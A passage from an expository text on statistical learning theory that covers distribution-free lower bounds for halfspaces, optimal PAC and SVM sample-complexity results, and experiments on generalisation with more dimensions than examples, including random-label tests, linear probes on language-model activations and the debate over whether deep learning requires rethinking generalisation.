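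The growth function, like the VC dimension, ignores where the inputs lie. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also analysed a quantity that depends on the distribution, the *entropy*, which is the expected logarithm of the number of labellings that the class produces on a random sample. They proved that uniform convergence holds for a given distribution exactly when the entropy divided by $n$ tends to zero. For halfspaces, though, using the entropy instead of the growth function gains almost nothing. If the inputs have a density, a random sample is in general position with probability 1, and Cover's count is the same for every such sample, so the entropy equals the logarithm of the worst-case count. The entropy is smaller when the data lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, but not when they only lie close to one, because the number of labellings does not depend on distances and even a tiny displacement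 restores general position.

Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, defends the worst-case view with a theorem about minimising training error. As $n$ grows, the method's training error and its error on new data both converge to the lowest error in the class if and only if the largest amount by which any classifier's error on new data exceeds its training error converges to zero. Vapnik concludes that any analysis of the method "must be a worst case analysis". The theorem applies to a fixed class and a growing sample, and to training-error minimisation with no preference among classifiers that tie. When $d$ exceeds $n$ and the points are in general position, infinitely many halfspaces tie at zero training error, and an algorithm such as the hard-margin SVM selects a particular one.

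## Lower bounds: why no distribution-free guarantee can avoid the dimension

For every learning algorithm there are distributions on which it needs a number of examples proportional to $d$, even though some halfspace labels every point correctly. Any distribution-free guarantee must therefore grow with $d$, even if its proof avoids the wasteful union bound over labellings and improves on the generous constants in the classical theorems.

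### Blank emails and one-word emails

Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved this in 1989, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*. For any class, they take a largest set of points that the class shatters, give one of them most of the probability, and divide the rest equally among the others. For halfspaces, the points can be the origin and the unit vectors $e_1,\dots,e_d$. In the dictionary representation of texts, the origin is a blank email and $e_i$ is an email that consists of the $i$-th word alone.

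Let blank emails have probability $1-\rho$ and each one-word email probability $\rho/d$. Blank emails are always labelled −1. For each word, a fair coin toss fixes the label of its one-word email before the learner sees any data. Halfspaces shatter these points, so some halfspace reproduces all the labels however the coins land, and the problem is realisable.

The labels of the words in the sample carry no information about the other words, so the learner can only guess those. A new email contains an unseen word with probability $\rho(1-\rho/d)^n$, and a guess is wrong half the time. Averaged over coin tosses and samples, every algorithm therefore has

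$$\text{expected error} \ \ge\ \frac{\rho}{2}\left(1-\frac{\rho}{d}\right)^{n}.$$

If the average error over coin tosses is this large, then at least one assignment of labels gives the algorithm an error at least this large. The argument applies to any algorithm, however long it runs and whether or not it returns a halfspace. It applies even if the learner knows the probability of every email in advance, because only the labels are hidden. The max-margin classifier, for instance, gives weight 0 to every word missing from its sample, so it labels every unseen word as it would a blank email and gets about half of them wrong.

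### From unseen words to d/ε examples

The upper bounds guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. To get a lower bound of the same form, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues set $\rho = 8\varepsilon$ and consider a sample of $n = d/(32\varepsilon)$ examples. On average, $d/4$ of these are one-word emails. The probability of $d/2$ or more such emails is at most $e^{-d/12}$, which is at most about 0.92. So with probability at least about 8%, at least half of the words are missing from the sample.

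When that happens, the learner mislabels at least $d/4$ words on average. Each word has probability $8\varepsilon/d$, so the average error is at least $2\varepsilon$. The error is never more than $8\varepsilon$ if the learner gets blank emails right, which it may as well do. If $p$ is the probability that the error exceeds $\varepsilon$, then $2\varepsilon \le 8\varepsilon p + \varepsilon(1-p)$, and hence $p \ge 1/7$. A seventh of 8% is more than 1%. Thus for any $\varepsilon \le 1/8$, an algorithm that guarantees error at most $\varepsilon$ with 99% confidence on every distribution needs more than

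$$\frac{d}{32\,\varepsilon}$$

examples. Any algorithm also needs about $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples, whatever the dimension, because a smaller sample can easily miss a region of probability $\varepsilon$ altogether.

For $d = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is only 3,125 examples, which is fewer than the number of dimensions. The classical upper bound is 5.6 million. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues made no serious attempt to optimise the constants, and a different choice of $\rho$ does much better. Setting $\rho = d/n$ gives, for $n \ge d$,

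$$\text{expected error} \ \ge\ \frac{d}{2en}\left(1-\frac1n\right).$$

Antos and Lugosi (1998), in *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning*, credit this bound to Vapnik and Chervonenkis. They also cite a learning rule by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth whose expected error is at most $v/n$ on every realisable distribution, where $v$ is the VC dimension. For halfspaces this upper bound is $(d+1)/n$, so the upper and lower bounds on the lowest achievable worst-case expected error differ by a factor of about 5.4.

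With as many examples as dimensions, every algorithm therefore has an expected error of at least 18% on some distribution. Bringing the worst case below 10% takes at least 1.8 examples per dimension. With fewer examples than dimensions, the bound is strongest at $\rho = 1$, which removes the blank emails. For 100,000 words and 5,000 training emails, the expected error is then 48%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

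Noisy labels make the worst case harder. Suppose each one-word email is spam with probability $1/2+\alpha$ or $1/2-\alpha$, depending on the word's coin. The sample contains each word about $n/d$ times, and telling the two cases apart takes on the order of $1/\alpha^2$ appearances. If $\alpha$ is about $\sqrt{d/n}$, the learner picks the wrong side for a constant fraction of the words, and its error exceeds that of the best halfspace by order $\sqrt{d/n}$, the same order as the agnostic upper bound. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) credit lower bounds of this kind to Vapnik and Chervonenkis and to Simon.

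### The worst halfspace that fits the sample

The lower bound for realisable problems, of order $d/n$, is smaller by a logarithmic factor than the VC bound for halfspaces without training errors, which is of order $d\ln(n/d)/n$. Kontorovich and Larsen prove that the logarithm is necessary in any distribution-free guarantee that covers *every* halfspace that fits the sample. For any $d \ge 2$ and $n > d$, they construct a distribution for which, with at least constant probability, some halfspace fits the sample perfectly but has an error of at least a constant times $d\ln(n/d)/n$. Earlier work had established this for other classes of the same VC dimension, but its construction did not seem to carry over to halfspaces.

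For even $d$, Kontorovich and Larsen group the coordinates into $d/2$ pairs and place $k$ evenly spaced points on the unit circle in each pair's plane. All the points are equally likely and have the label +1. In the plane, a line can separate any one point on a circle from the rest. They show that a single halfspace can do this on all the circles at once, cutting off one chosen point or none on each. If the sample misses a point on a circle, a halfspace can mislabel that point and still fit the sample.

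The logarithm arises as in the coupon collector's problem, where seeing all of $k$ equally likely points takes about $k\ln k$ draws. With 100 examples per dimension, each circle receives about 200 draws. If each circle has 50 points, each point appears four times on average, but there is a 60% chance that at least one never appears. The worst halfspace that fits the sample mislabels one missing point on each circle that has any, for an error of about 1.2%. In the general proof, $k$ is about $8n/(d\ln(n/d))$, and the error is at least $d\ln(n/d)/(144n)$ with probability at least 1/15.

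This distribution is easy to learn, since a rule that always predicts +1 makes no errors on it. It becomes hard only if the guarantee must hold for whichever halfspace an adversary picks after seeing the sample. On the one-word emails, by contrast, every algorithm has to guess.

### Lines through the origin in the plane

Homogeneous halfspaces in the plane are an exception. For these, Kontorovich and Larsen prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every halfspace that fits the sample has error at most $\ln(2/\delta)/n$, which has no factor of $\ln n$. At $n = 1{,}000$ and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.37%.

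The label that such a halfspace gives to a point depends only on the point's direction, so we can move all the data onto the unit circle. Every halfspace is then a semicircle. Turning the correct semicircle anticlockwise by an angle $t$ changes the labels in two opposite wedges of angle $t$. As $t$ grows, these wedges only expand. Now turn until the wedges first have probability at least $\varepsilon$. Any semicircle turned anticlockwise that has an error above $\varepsilon$ mislabels everything in these wedges, so it can fit the sample only if no example lies there. The probability of that is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The same holds for clockwise turns, so the probability that any halfspace with error above $\varepsilon$ fits the sample is at most

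$$2(1-\varepsilon)^n \le 2e^{-\varepsilon n},$$

and setting this equal to $\delta$ gives the theorem. The union bound needs only two events, one for each direction. With an offset, a line can also cut off any single point on a circle. The regions where these lines err do not contain one another, so two events are not enough.

*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) gives a general criterion for this difference. The *star number* of a class is the size of the largest labelled sample that the class can fit and can still fit after a change to any single label. If it is finite, every algorithm that fits its sample has an expected error of order $1/n$ on every distribution. If it is infinite, the best such guarantee is of order $\ln(n)/n$. For lines through the origin the star number is 2, because only the first example the line meets as it turns in each direction can change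 label without the others changing. For lines with an offset it is infinite, because a line can separate any one point from the rest, however many points are placed on a circle.

The exception does not extend to higher dimensions. Homogeneous halfspaces in three dimensions include all offset halfspaces in the plane, since one coordinate can be fixed at 1.

### Better algorithms remove the logarithm but not d

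A guarantee for one algorithm need not cover the worst halfspace that fits the sample. In 1989, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues asked whether some algorithm always succeeds with on the order of $v/\varepsilon + \ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples, which would match the lower bound. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, proved that one does. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for guarantees with an $\varepsilon$ and a $\delta$.) The algorithm trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the sample and takes a majority vote.

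To see why voting helps, take a classifier with error $\eta$ and train a second one on $n$ fresh examples. About $\eta n$ of these fall in the region where the first classifier is wrong. Within that region, the VC bound limits the second classifier's error rate to the order of $v\ln(\eta n/v)/(\eta n)$. Multiplying by $\eta$, the probability that both are wrong on a new point is of order

$$\frac{v\,\ln(\eta n/v)}{n}.$$

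If $\eta$ is already a constant times $v/n$, the logarithm is a constant. Hanneke arranges the votes recursively, so that each stage can use the small error of the stage before. Simon introduced this way of analysing joint mistakes, but the bound for Simon's algorithm still had a very slowly growing factor.

A much simpler algorithm also works. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, split the sample into three equal blocks, train one classifier on each, and take the majority vote, which is wrong only where at least two of the three are wrong. They prove that the error is at most $10^7(v+\ln(1/\delta))/n$. This bound exceeds 1 when there are fewer than ten million examples per unit of VC dimension, so the result matters for its rate.

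A majority vote of halfspaces is usually not a halfspace. The hard-margin SVM does return one, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis had essentially asked in 1974 whether it also achieves the optimal order. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, proved that it does. In the realisable setting, the max-margin classifier needs on the order of

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon}+\frac1\varepsilon\ln\frac1\delta$$

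examples in the worst case. Nobody had previously proved this for any algorithm that returns a halfspace.

The proof uses the fact that at most $d+1$ of the training examples determine the max-margin classifier, so removing any other example leaves it unchanged. The bound on the expected error then follows from a 1966 argument. Draw $n+1$ examples, set one aside at random, and train on the other $n$. If the held-out example is not one of the at most $d+1$ that determine the classifier for the full set, leaving it out does not change the classifier, which therefore labels it correctly. The held-out example is one of them with probability at most $(d+1)/(n+1)$. Since it is also a fresh draw from $D$, the expected error is at most $(d+1)/(n+1)$.

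A bound that holds with high probability takes one more step. Split the sample into $2(d+1)$ equal blocks. Some $d+1$ of the blocks contain all the decisive examples, and there are at most $4^{d+1}$ ways to choose $d+1$ blocks. Training on the right choice alone gives the same classifier as the whole sample. The remaining blocks contain at least $n/2-(d+1)$ examples, which serve as fresh test data, and the classifier makes no mistakes on them. For any one choice of blocks, a classifier with error above $\varepsilon$ passes such a test with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon(n-2(d+1))/2}$. The union bound over the choices gives, for $n > 2(d+1)$ and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

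$$\mathrm{err}_D(h) < \frac{2}{n-2(d+1)}\left((d+1)\ln 4+\ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

The VC bound contains a factor equal to the number of labellings, which grows with $n$. Here the factor is $4^{d+1}$ at any sample size, so no $\log n$ term appears.

The table compares this bound with the classical one, both at 95% confidence, for the three problem sizes used earlier. The last column gives a lower bound on any algorithm's expected error under its worst-case distribution.

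| Inputs $d$ | Examples $n$ | Any halfspace that fits the sample | Max-margin classifier | Lower bound for all algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.028 | 0.0037 | 0.0002 |
| 784 | 60,000 | 0.23 | 0.037 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | vacuous | no bound | 0.18 |

In 10,000 dimensions, the max-margin classifier needs about 297,000 examples to guarantee at most 10% error, instead of 5.6 million. But the number required is still proportional to $d$, and the example of the one-word emails shows that it must be.

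### The order of the quantifiers

For every sample size $n \ge d$ and every algorithm, there is a distribution on which the expected error is at least $\frac{d}{2en}(1-\frac1n)$. This distribution can depend on both the sample size and the algorithm. No distribution labelled by a halfspace is hard for every algorithm, because an algorithm that ignores its sample and always returns that halfspace makes no errors. The theorem therefore does not show that photographs or emails are hard to classify in themselves, or even that they are hard for any algorithm in use.

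The hard distribution may depend on the sample size as well as on the algorithm, so it can change as $n$ grows. Suppose there are 1,000 words and $\rho = 0.08$. At $n = 12{,}500$ the expected error is 1.5%, which matches the lower bound for that sample size. With ten times as many examples from the same distribution, almost every word has appeared and the expected error is about two in a million. The lower bound at $n = 125{,}000$ is still 0.15%, but it comes from a different distribution, in which one-word emails are ten times rarer.

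Antos and Lugosi asked whether the error can remain of order $d/n$ on a single distribution as the sample grows. This is impossible for a finite class, because the error then falls exponentially fast on every fixed distribution. Halfspaces on dictionary vectors, whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, form a finite class, although the exponential fall may begin only at enormous sample sizes. For halfspaces on real-valued inputs, the error can remain of order $d/n$. Antos and Lugosi spread the data evenly over $d$ line segments, each with its own threshold between the two labels. If the segments lie along the coordinate axes, a single halfspace can cut all of them, each at any chosen point. The sample locates each threshold only to within the distance between neighbouring examples, which is proportional to $d/n$. For any sequence of learning rules, some fixed set of thresholds keeps the expected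 error above a value close to $d/(2n)$ at infinitely many sample sizes.

*Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) extends this to general classes, showing that a single input distribution can be hard for every algorithm, with only the labels depending on the algorithm. Unlabelled examples would therefore not help, however many there were.

*An Impossibility Result for High Dimensional Supervised Learning*, a 2013 paper, calls the VC lower bounds pessimistic because they rely on pathological distributions concentrated on $v$ points. The line-segment example shows that a distribution can be hard without this concentration, and some distributions that spread inputs evenly in all directions are hard too. In both the email and line-segment examples, label information about one coordinate reveals nothing about the others. Real emails contain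 many words, and related words often indicate the same label, so a single email can be informative about many weights. The theorem does not determine how much this reduces the number of examples needed.

The lower bound would be wrong if someone proved that an algorithm needs a number of examples that grows more slowly than $d$ to reach, say, 10% error with 99% confidence on every distribution that a halfspace labels correctly. It would also be wrong if an algorithm's average error on the one-word emails, with fresh coin tosses each time, were below $\frac{\rho}{2}(1-\frac{\rho}{d})^n$.

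The lower bound is compatible with theorems that assume something about the distribution, such as a large margin. It is also compatible with guarantees that hold for every distribution but whose value depends on the sample, as long as they are weak on the hard distributions. Nor does it rule out a small test error in practice. A spam filter trained on 5,000 emails with 100,000 possible words may well mislabel only 2% of new emails, since real emails need not follow any of the hard distributions.

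## Experiments in which classifiers generalise with more dimensions than examples

By the mid-1990s, researchers were training linear classifiers with low test error in spaces with billions of times more dimensions than training examples. Later experiments used classifiers that could fit any labels, including random ones.

### Handwritten digits and products of pixels

Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, trained classifiers on 7,300 handwritten digits from US mail and tested them on another 2,000. Each image has 16 by 16 pixels, so $d = 256$, far below $n$. They then raised the dimension. A degree-2 classifier takes products of two pixels as its inputs, a degree-3 classifier takes products of three, and so on. A halfspace in this larger *feature space* has a curved boundary in the original pixel space.

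Nobody has to write out the long feature vectors, because an SVM uses the examples only through their dot products. For degree 2,

$$(x\cdot x')^2 = \sum_{i,j}(x_ix_j)(x'_ix'_j).$$

The right-hand side is a dot product of two vectors with $256^2$ coordinates each. Computing the left-hand side takes 256 multiplications and one squaring. A function that computes dot products in a feature space this way is called a *kernel*.

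Cortes and Vapnik trained one classifier per digit to separate it from the other nine, and gave each test image the label of the classifier with the highest score. They used a *soft-margin* SVM, which allows some training errors, with a penalty, to get a wider margin on the remaining points.

| Degree | Test error | Support vectors per classifier | Dimension of feature space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 200 | 256 |
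| 2 | 4.7% | 127 | about 33,000 |
| 3 | 4.4% | 148 | about $10^6$ |
| 4 | 4.3% | 165 | about $10^9$ |
| 5 | 4.3% | 175 | about $10^{12}$ |
| 6 | 4.2% | 185 | about $10^{14}$ |
| 7 | 4.3% | 190 | about $10^{16}$ |

The dimensions are approximate, and the larger ones count the same product of pixels several times in different orders. Counting each product once gives about $1.6\times10^{13}$ dimensions at degree 7, which is still two billion times the number of training digits.

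The error falls from degree 1 to degree 2 because no halfspace on raw pixels separates these digits well. Even on the training set, the linear classifiers made 34 mistakes each on average. From degree 2 onwards the dimension exceeds $n$ and the classical bound is vacuous, yet the error stays between 4.2% and 4.7% while the dimension grows by a factor of hundreds of millions. With 2,000 test images the standard error is about half a percentage point, so the experiment cannot rank these degrees, but a large rise in error would have been easy to see. The best two-layer neural network in the comparison had an error of 6.6%, a five-layer network designed for digits 5.1%, and people 2.5%.

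The number of support vectors listed in the table might also matter. These are the training examples that determine the classifier. For separable data, the held-out-example argument given earlier bounds the expected error by the expected number of support vectors divided by $n$. At degree 7 the observed ratio is 190/7,300, or 2.6%. Cortes and Vapnik report that, for individual classifiers, this ratio never exceeded 3% and the test error never exceeded 1.5%. The bound does not include the dimension. But the number of support vectors is known only after training, and the bound does not explain why it was so small.

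They also trained a degree-4 classifier on 60,000 larger digit images, without preprocessing, and reached an error of 1.1%. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not have changed this result, because a dot product does not depend on the order of the coordinates. The classifier therefore used no built-in knowledge of which pixels are neighbours.

### More words than documents

Text data is naturally high-dimensional. In *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines*, Joachims (1998) gave each word stem its own coordinate and trained SVMs to assign documents to topics. One training set contained 9,603 Reuters news stories with 9,962 distinct terms, and another contained 10,000 medical abstracts from the Ohsumed collection with 15,561 terms.

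Most topics are rare, so a classifier that never assigns documents to a topic has high accuracy. Joachims therefore used precision, the fraction of documents assigned to a topic that belong there, and recall, the fraction of the topic's documents that the classifier finds. Adjusting the threshold raises one and lowers the other, and the *breakeven point* is the value at which they are equal. On Reuters, SVMs with polynomial kernels reached 86.0 and SVMs with Gaussian kernels 86.4. On Ohsumed they reached 65.9 and 66.0, against 59.1 for the best of four older methods.

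Every SVM that Joachims tried on Reuters, from a plain halfspace on word counts to a polynomial of degree 5, beat all four older methods. If anything, the comparison favoured the older methods, because he chose their settings by their performance on the test documents. Even the degree-2 classifier works with about 50 million products of terms.

At the time, researchers usually discarded most of the words before training, as a precaution. The rule of thumb drawn from Cover's curve would keep at most about 4,800 of the Reuters terms. Joachims ranked the terms by how informative each was about the topic of corporate acquisitions, removed the top 4,000, and trained a simple probabilistic classifier on the rest. It still did much better than chance, so the extra dimensions carried information that would have been lost by removing them.

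Joachims argues that SVMs should work well on text partly because halfspaces separate all the Ohsumed topics. But with 15,561 dimensions and 10,000 documents in general position, halfspaces would separate *any* labelling. Perfect separation therefore tells us nothing about the topics, and the evidence that SVMs work well on text comes from their test scores.

### Exact fits with no regularisation

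A soft margin is a form of *regularisation*, a deliberate preference for some classifiers at the expense of fitting the training data. This preference might keep the SVM within a small part of its class. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues removed regularisation altogether.

Their starting point is a linear model with $d \ge n$ that learns by stochastic gradient descent, which corrects the weights after looking at one example at a time. If $w$ starts at zero, every correction adds a multiple of a training example, so at the end $w = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$ for some numbers $\alpha_i$. If the model also fits every label exactly, then

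$$\sum_{i=1}^n (x_j\cdot x_i)\,\alpha_i = y_j \qquad\text{for } j = 1,\dots,n.$$

These are $n$ equations in $n$ unknowns, which a computer can solve directly. Replacing $x_j\cdot x_i$ with a kernel gives an exact fit in the kernel's feature space. The Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2s^2}$ with width $s$, has an infinite-dimensional feature space. With this kernel, the equations have a solution for any labels if the inputs are distinct.

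On MNIST, with its 60,000 training digits, solving these equations took under three minutes on a workstation and gave a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with a fixed wavelet filter reduced the error to 0.6%. Adding regularisation improved neither result. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels had a test error of 46%, compared with 90% for random guessing. Preprocessing with a convolutional network of 32,000 random, untrained filters reduced the error to 17%, and adding regularisation reduced it further to 15%.

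The two unregularised CIFAR10 classifiers both fit the training labels exactly, and both come from classes that could have fitted any other labels. Counting the labellings each class can produce therefore does not distinguish them, even though one makes almost three times as many test errors as the other. The weight norms of the two MNIST classifiers also do not rank them correctly by test error.

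A classifier can also fit the training labels exactly and still generalise badly. Zhang and colleagues note that one can add the test images, with random labels, to the equations and solve again. The resulting classifier still fits every training label but does no better than chance on the test images. The class therefore contains both this classifier and the one that generalises, and the learning algorithm picked the one that generalises.

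### Linear probes on language models

Halfspaces with far more dimensions than examples are now routine in research on language models. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, to find out whether they encode some property. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples, which are prompts in which values conflict. The probe is trained to predict, from the model's state just before it answers, whether the answer will be labelled as derailing.

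With 82 dimensions per example, a perfect fit to the training data is no evidence that the probe generalises, so the researchers ignore the training accuracy. They divide the examples into five parts, train on four and score the probe on the fifth, choosing the regularisation strength by a further split inside the training part. They then repeat the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels and check whether the real labels give a higher held-out score. This measures generalisation directly instead of relying on a theorem about the class of classifiers, but with only 100 examples the standard error can be as large as five percentage points.

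*To See or To Please* (2026) reports a random-label control in a case where the signal is strong. Probes on 1,000 activations from vision-language models had at least 99% held-out accuracy at distinguishing inputs with usable images from those without. With random labels, the same kind of probe stayed at chance in every layer of the three models tested. The researchers first compressed the activations to 128 dimensions, so this probe had more examples than dimensions. The classical bound is still of little use, because even if the 128 directions are treated as fixed in advance, its explicit form with 800 training examples allows a generalisation gap of 0.76.

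A high held-out score shows that a probe works on new data of the same kind, but not which property it detects. The probes in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% held-out accuracy, and a shuffling test confirmed that this was not due to chance. These probes generalised perfectly in the sense of statistical learning theory, but they succeeded because the three kinds of task came in different formats.

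### The same network with true and random labels

Shuffled labels can also test a theory of generalisation. Zhang and colleagues took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, replaced every label with a random one of the ten classes, and trained standard neural networks on them. They used the same architecture, training algorithm and settings as for the true labels. The table gives the runs without regularisation or *data augmentation*, which enlarges the training set with altered copies of the images. Inception and AlexNet are small versions of those convolutional networks, and the other two are plain layered networks with 512 units per hidden layer.

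| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

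Test accuracy on random labels has to be about 10%, because the labels are unrelated to the images. Surprisingly, the networks memorised 50,000 random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the real ones. They also fitted images whose pixels had been scrambled, and images of pure noise. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy on random labels.

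Regularisation does not explain the difference in test accuracy between networks trained on true labels and those trained on random labels. Inception's test accuracy on true labels was 89.05% with data augmentation and a penalty on large weights, and 85.75% without them, so most of its accuracy did not depend on either. With the penalty alone, Inception could still fit the random labels, although AlexNet could not.

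Suppose a bound $B$ depends only on the class of classifiers, the number of examples $n$ and the confidence level $1-\delta$. For every distribution, the gap must be at most $B$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Inception had a gap of 0.90 on photographs with random labels, so unless that sample was very unusual, $B$ is at least 0.90, and no sharper constant or better proof can lower it further. The run with true labels had a gap of 0.14, but the same $B$ applies because the class, $n$ and $\delta$ are unchanged. A bound that also depends on the images has the same problem, because both runs use the same images.

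This argument applies to the VC dimension and the Rademacher complexity. For two-class versions of the task, a perfect fit to coin-flip labels implies a Rademacher complexity near 1. A single random labelling is good evidence for this, because changing one label alters the best achievable agreement by at most $2/n$, so that agreement hardly varies between labellings. Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to *uniform stability*, which measures how much changing one training example can alter an algorithm's predictions. It is a worst-case property of the algorithm and again takes the same value for both runs.

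Counting only the networks that training can reach does not make the class simple enough to explain generalisation. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain why in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, a philosophical analysis of the debate. If the reachable networks formed a simple class, training error would be close to test error, and random labels would produce a high training error, but they produced none. The argument does not apply to a class chosen to suit the distribution, such as the networks that training reaches on correctly labelled photographs, or to bounds that depend on the trained weights or the margin, which can differ between training on correct labels and training on random ones.

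For halfspaces with $d \ge n$ the experiment is hardly necessary, given Cover's count. Zhang and colleagues prove that networks with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can also fit any labels. Project the $n$ inputs onto a line on which they land at distinct positions $t_1 < \dots < t_n$, and use the function

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\max(t-b_j,0), \qquad b_1<t_1<b_2<t_2<\dots<b_n<t_n .$$

At $t_1$ only the first term is non-zero, so $w_1$ can be set to give the first input its label. At $t_2$ only the first two terms are non-zero, so $w_2$ can be set to give the second input its label without changing the first. Repeating this fits all $n$ labels. For the 50,000 CIFAR10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights, a sixteenth of the number in Inception. The proof does not show whether gradient descent would find such weights, but the experiment shows that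 it does find a perfect fit in ordinary networks.

### The VC dimension of a neural network

For a halfspace the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable weights, counting the offset. For deep networks it can be much larger. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, consider networks whose units apply a piecewise linear function, such as $\max(0,t)$, to a weighted sum of their inputs. Let $v(P,L)$ be the largest VC dimension of any such network with $P$ weights and $L$ layers. For some constants $c$ and $C$,

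$$c\,PL\log(P/L) \;\le\; v(P,L) \;\le\; C\,PL\log P .$$

The upper bound holds for every network of that size, while the lower bound holds for specially built ones.

Depth multiplies the VC dimension because a deep network can store many labels in one weight. In the construction, each point is a pair $(j,i)$, and its label is the $i$-th binary digit of a weight $a_j$. The first layer selects $a_j$, and the later layers read its digits one by one up to the $i$-th. With a million weights $a_j$ of ten digits each, a network with 53 layers and 1,000,322 weights in total shatters ten million points. Bartlett and colleagues gain the logarithmic factor with a more efficient way of reading several digits at once.

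These theorems allow weights of unlimited precision. A computer that stores each of the $P$ weights in 16 bits can represent at most $2^{16P}$ different networks, so their VC dimension is at most $16P$, and the union bound for finite classes applies directly.

A large language model might have about 100 billion weights, 100 layers and 15 trillion training *tokens*, the words and word fragments that it learns to predict. For such a model, $PL\log_2P$ is about $3.7\times10^{14}$, or 24 times the number of tokens. The theorem does not strictly apply, because language models use *attention*, which multiplies activations together and is not piecewise linear. The union bound over 16-bit weights does not depend on the architecture. If the tokens were independent examples, it would limit the gap in the rate of wrong predictions to 0.19. But neighbouring tokens depend heavily on each other. If only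 whole documents of 1,000 tokens are independent, there are 15 billion examples and the bound is 6.1.

Whether such a model has "more dimensions than examples" thus depends on what one counts. With 150 tokens per weight, it is not overparameterised in the usual sense, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) makes the same point about many language models. The small Inception network is a clearer case of more dimensions than examples, because it has 33 weights per image. With 32-bit weights, the union bound allows it a generalisation gap of up to 19.

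### Does the theory need rethinking?

Zhang and colleagues called their results a conceptual challenge to statistical learning theory. They argued that nobody had yet found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple". They maintained this view in an extended version of the paper in 2021.

Wilson replies that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not explain the experiments. He argues that people mistook these measures for the whole theory, and that an equally old part of it handles large hypothesis classes without difficulty.

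The theorem he has in mind is the union bound with unequal shares. Before seeing the data, assign every classifier $h$ in a countable class a share $\pi(h)$, with the shares adding up to at most 1. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each $h$ with failure probability $\delta\pi(h)$. The failure probabilities add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $h$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}_D(h) \le \mathrm{err}_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\pi(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}} .$$

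Equal shares give the bound for finite classes. With unequal shares, a classifier with a large share gets a good guarantee no matter how many others there are. A natural choice is to give larger shares to classifiers with shorter descriptions, such as those that compress to smaller files.

This bound can differ between the two CIFAR10 runs. There are $10^{50{,}000}$ ways to label the training images, and the shares of the classifiers that fit them must sum to at most 1. A classifier that fits a typical random labelling therefore has a share of about $10^{-50{,}000}$ at most, and the bound is at least 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be. A classifier that fits the true labels might have a far larger share. With $\pi(h) = e^{-5{,}000}$, the bound would be about 0.22. Whether trained networks are that compressible is an empirical question, and researchers have computed non-vacuous bounds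 for some of them.

Wilson also argues that these results are not special to neural networks, and one of his examples is a linear model. It fits a polynomial of degree 150 to a few points, with a penalty $\sum_j\gamma^jw_j^2$, $\gamma>1$, that penalises higher powers more heavily. The fit is close to a line when the points lie on one, but the model also fits points that are pure noise. A *Gaussian process*, a Bayesian method closely related to the kernel fits, also reproduces the CIFAR10 results, fitting partly random labels exactly and still predicting reasonably well. The probability it assigns to the training labels before seeing them falls as more of them are altered. Wilson calls such a preference among classifiers, which excludes none of them, a *soft inductive bias*.

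Assigning a share to each classifier works less well when weights are real numbers, because uncountably many classifiers cannot all have a positive share. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, instead use the combined share of all classifiers that behave almost like the trained one. For layered networks, this gives a bound that depends on how many directions each layer's activations effectively occupy. They present it as a departure from uniform convergence, which uses a single worst-case number for a whole class. Computing the compressed bound from the training sample alone requires a further condition, and how to verify it is an open problem.

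Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that the experiments contradict no theorem, but they object to the explanations proposed to replace the classical one. Classical theory proves that a class of low capacity has a small gap, whichever classifiers it contains. The newer accounts, including Wilson's, rely on a property of the individual classifier, such as small weights or a short description, and call it simplicity. This makes the preference for such classifiers sound like Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. But what counts as short depends on the language of the description, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects such a property to generalisation as capacity is connected to it.

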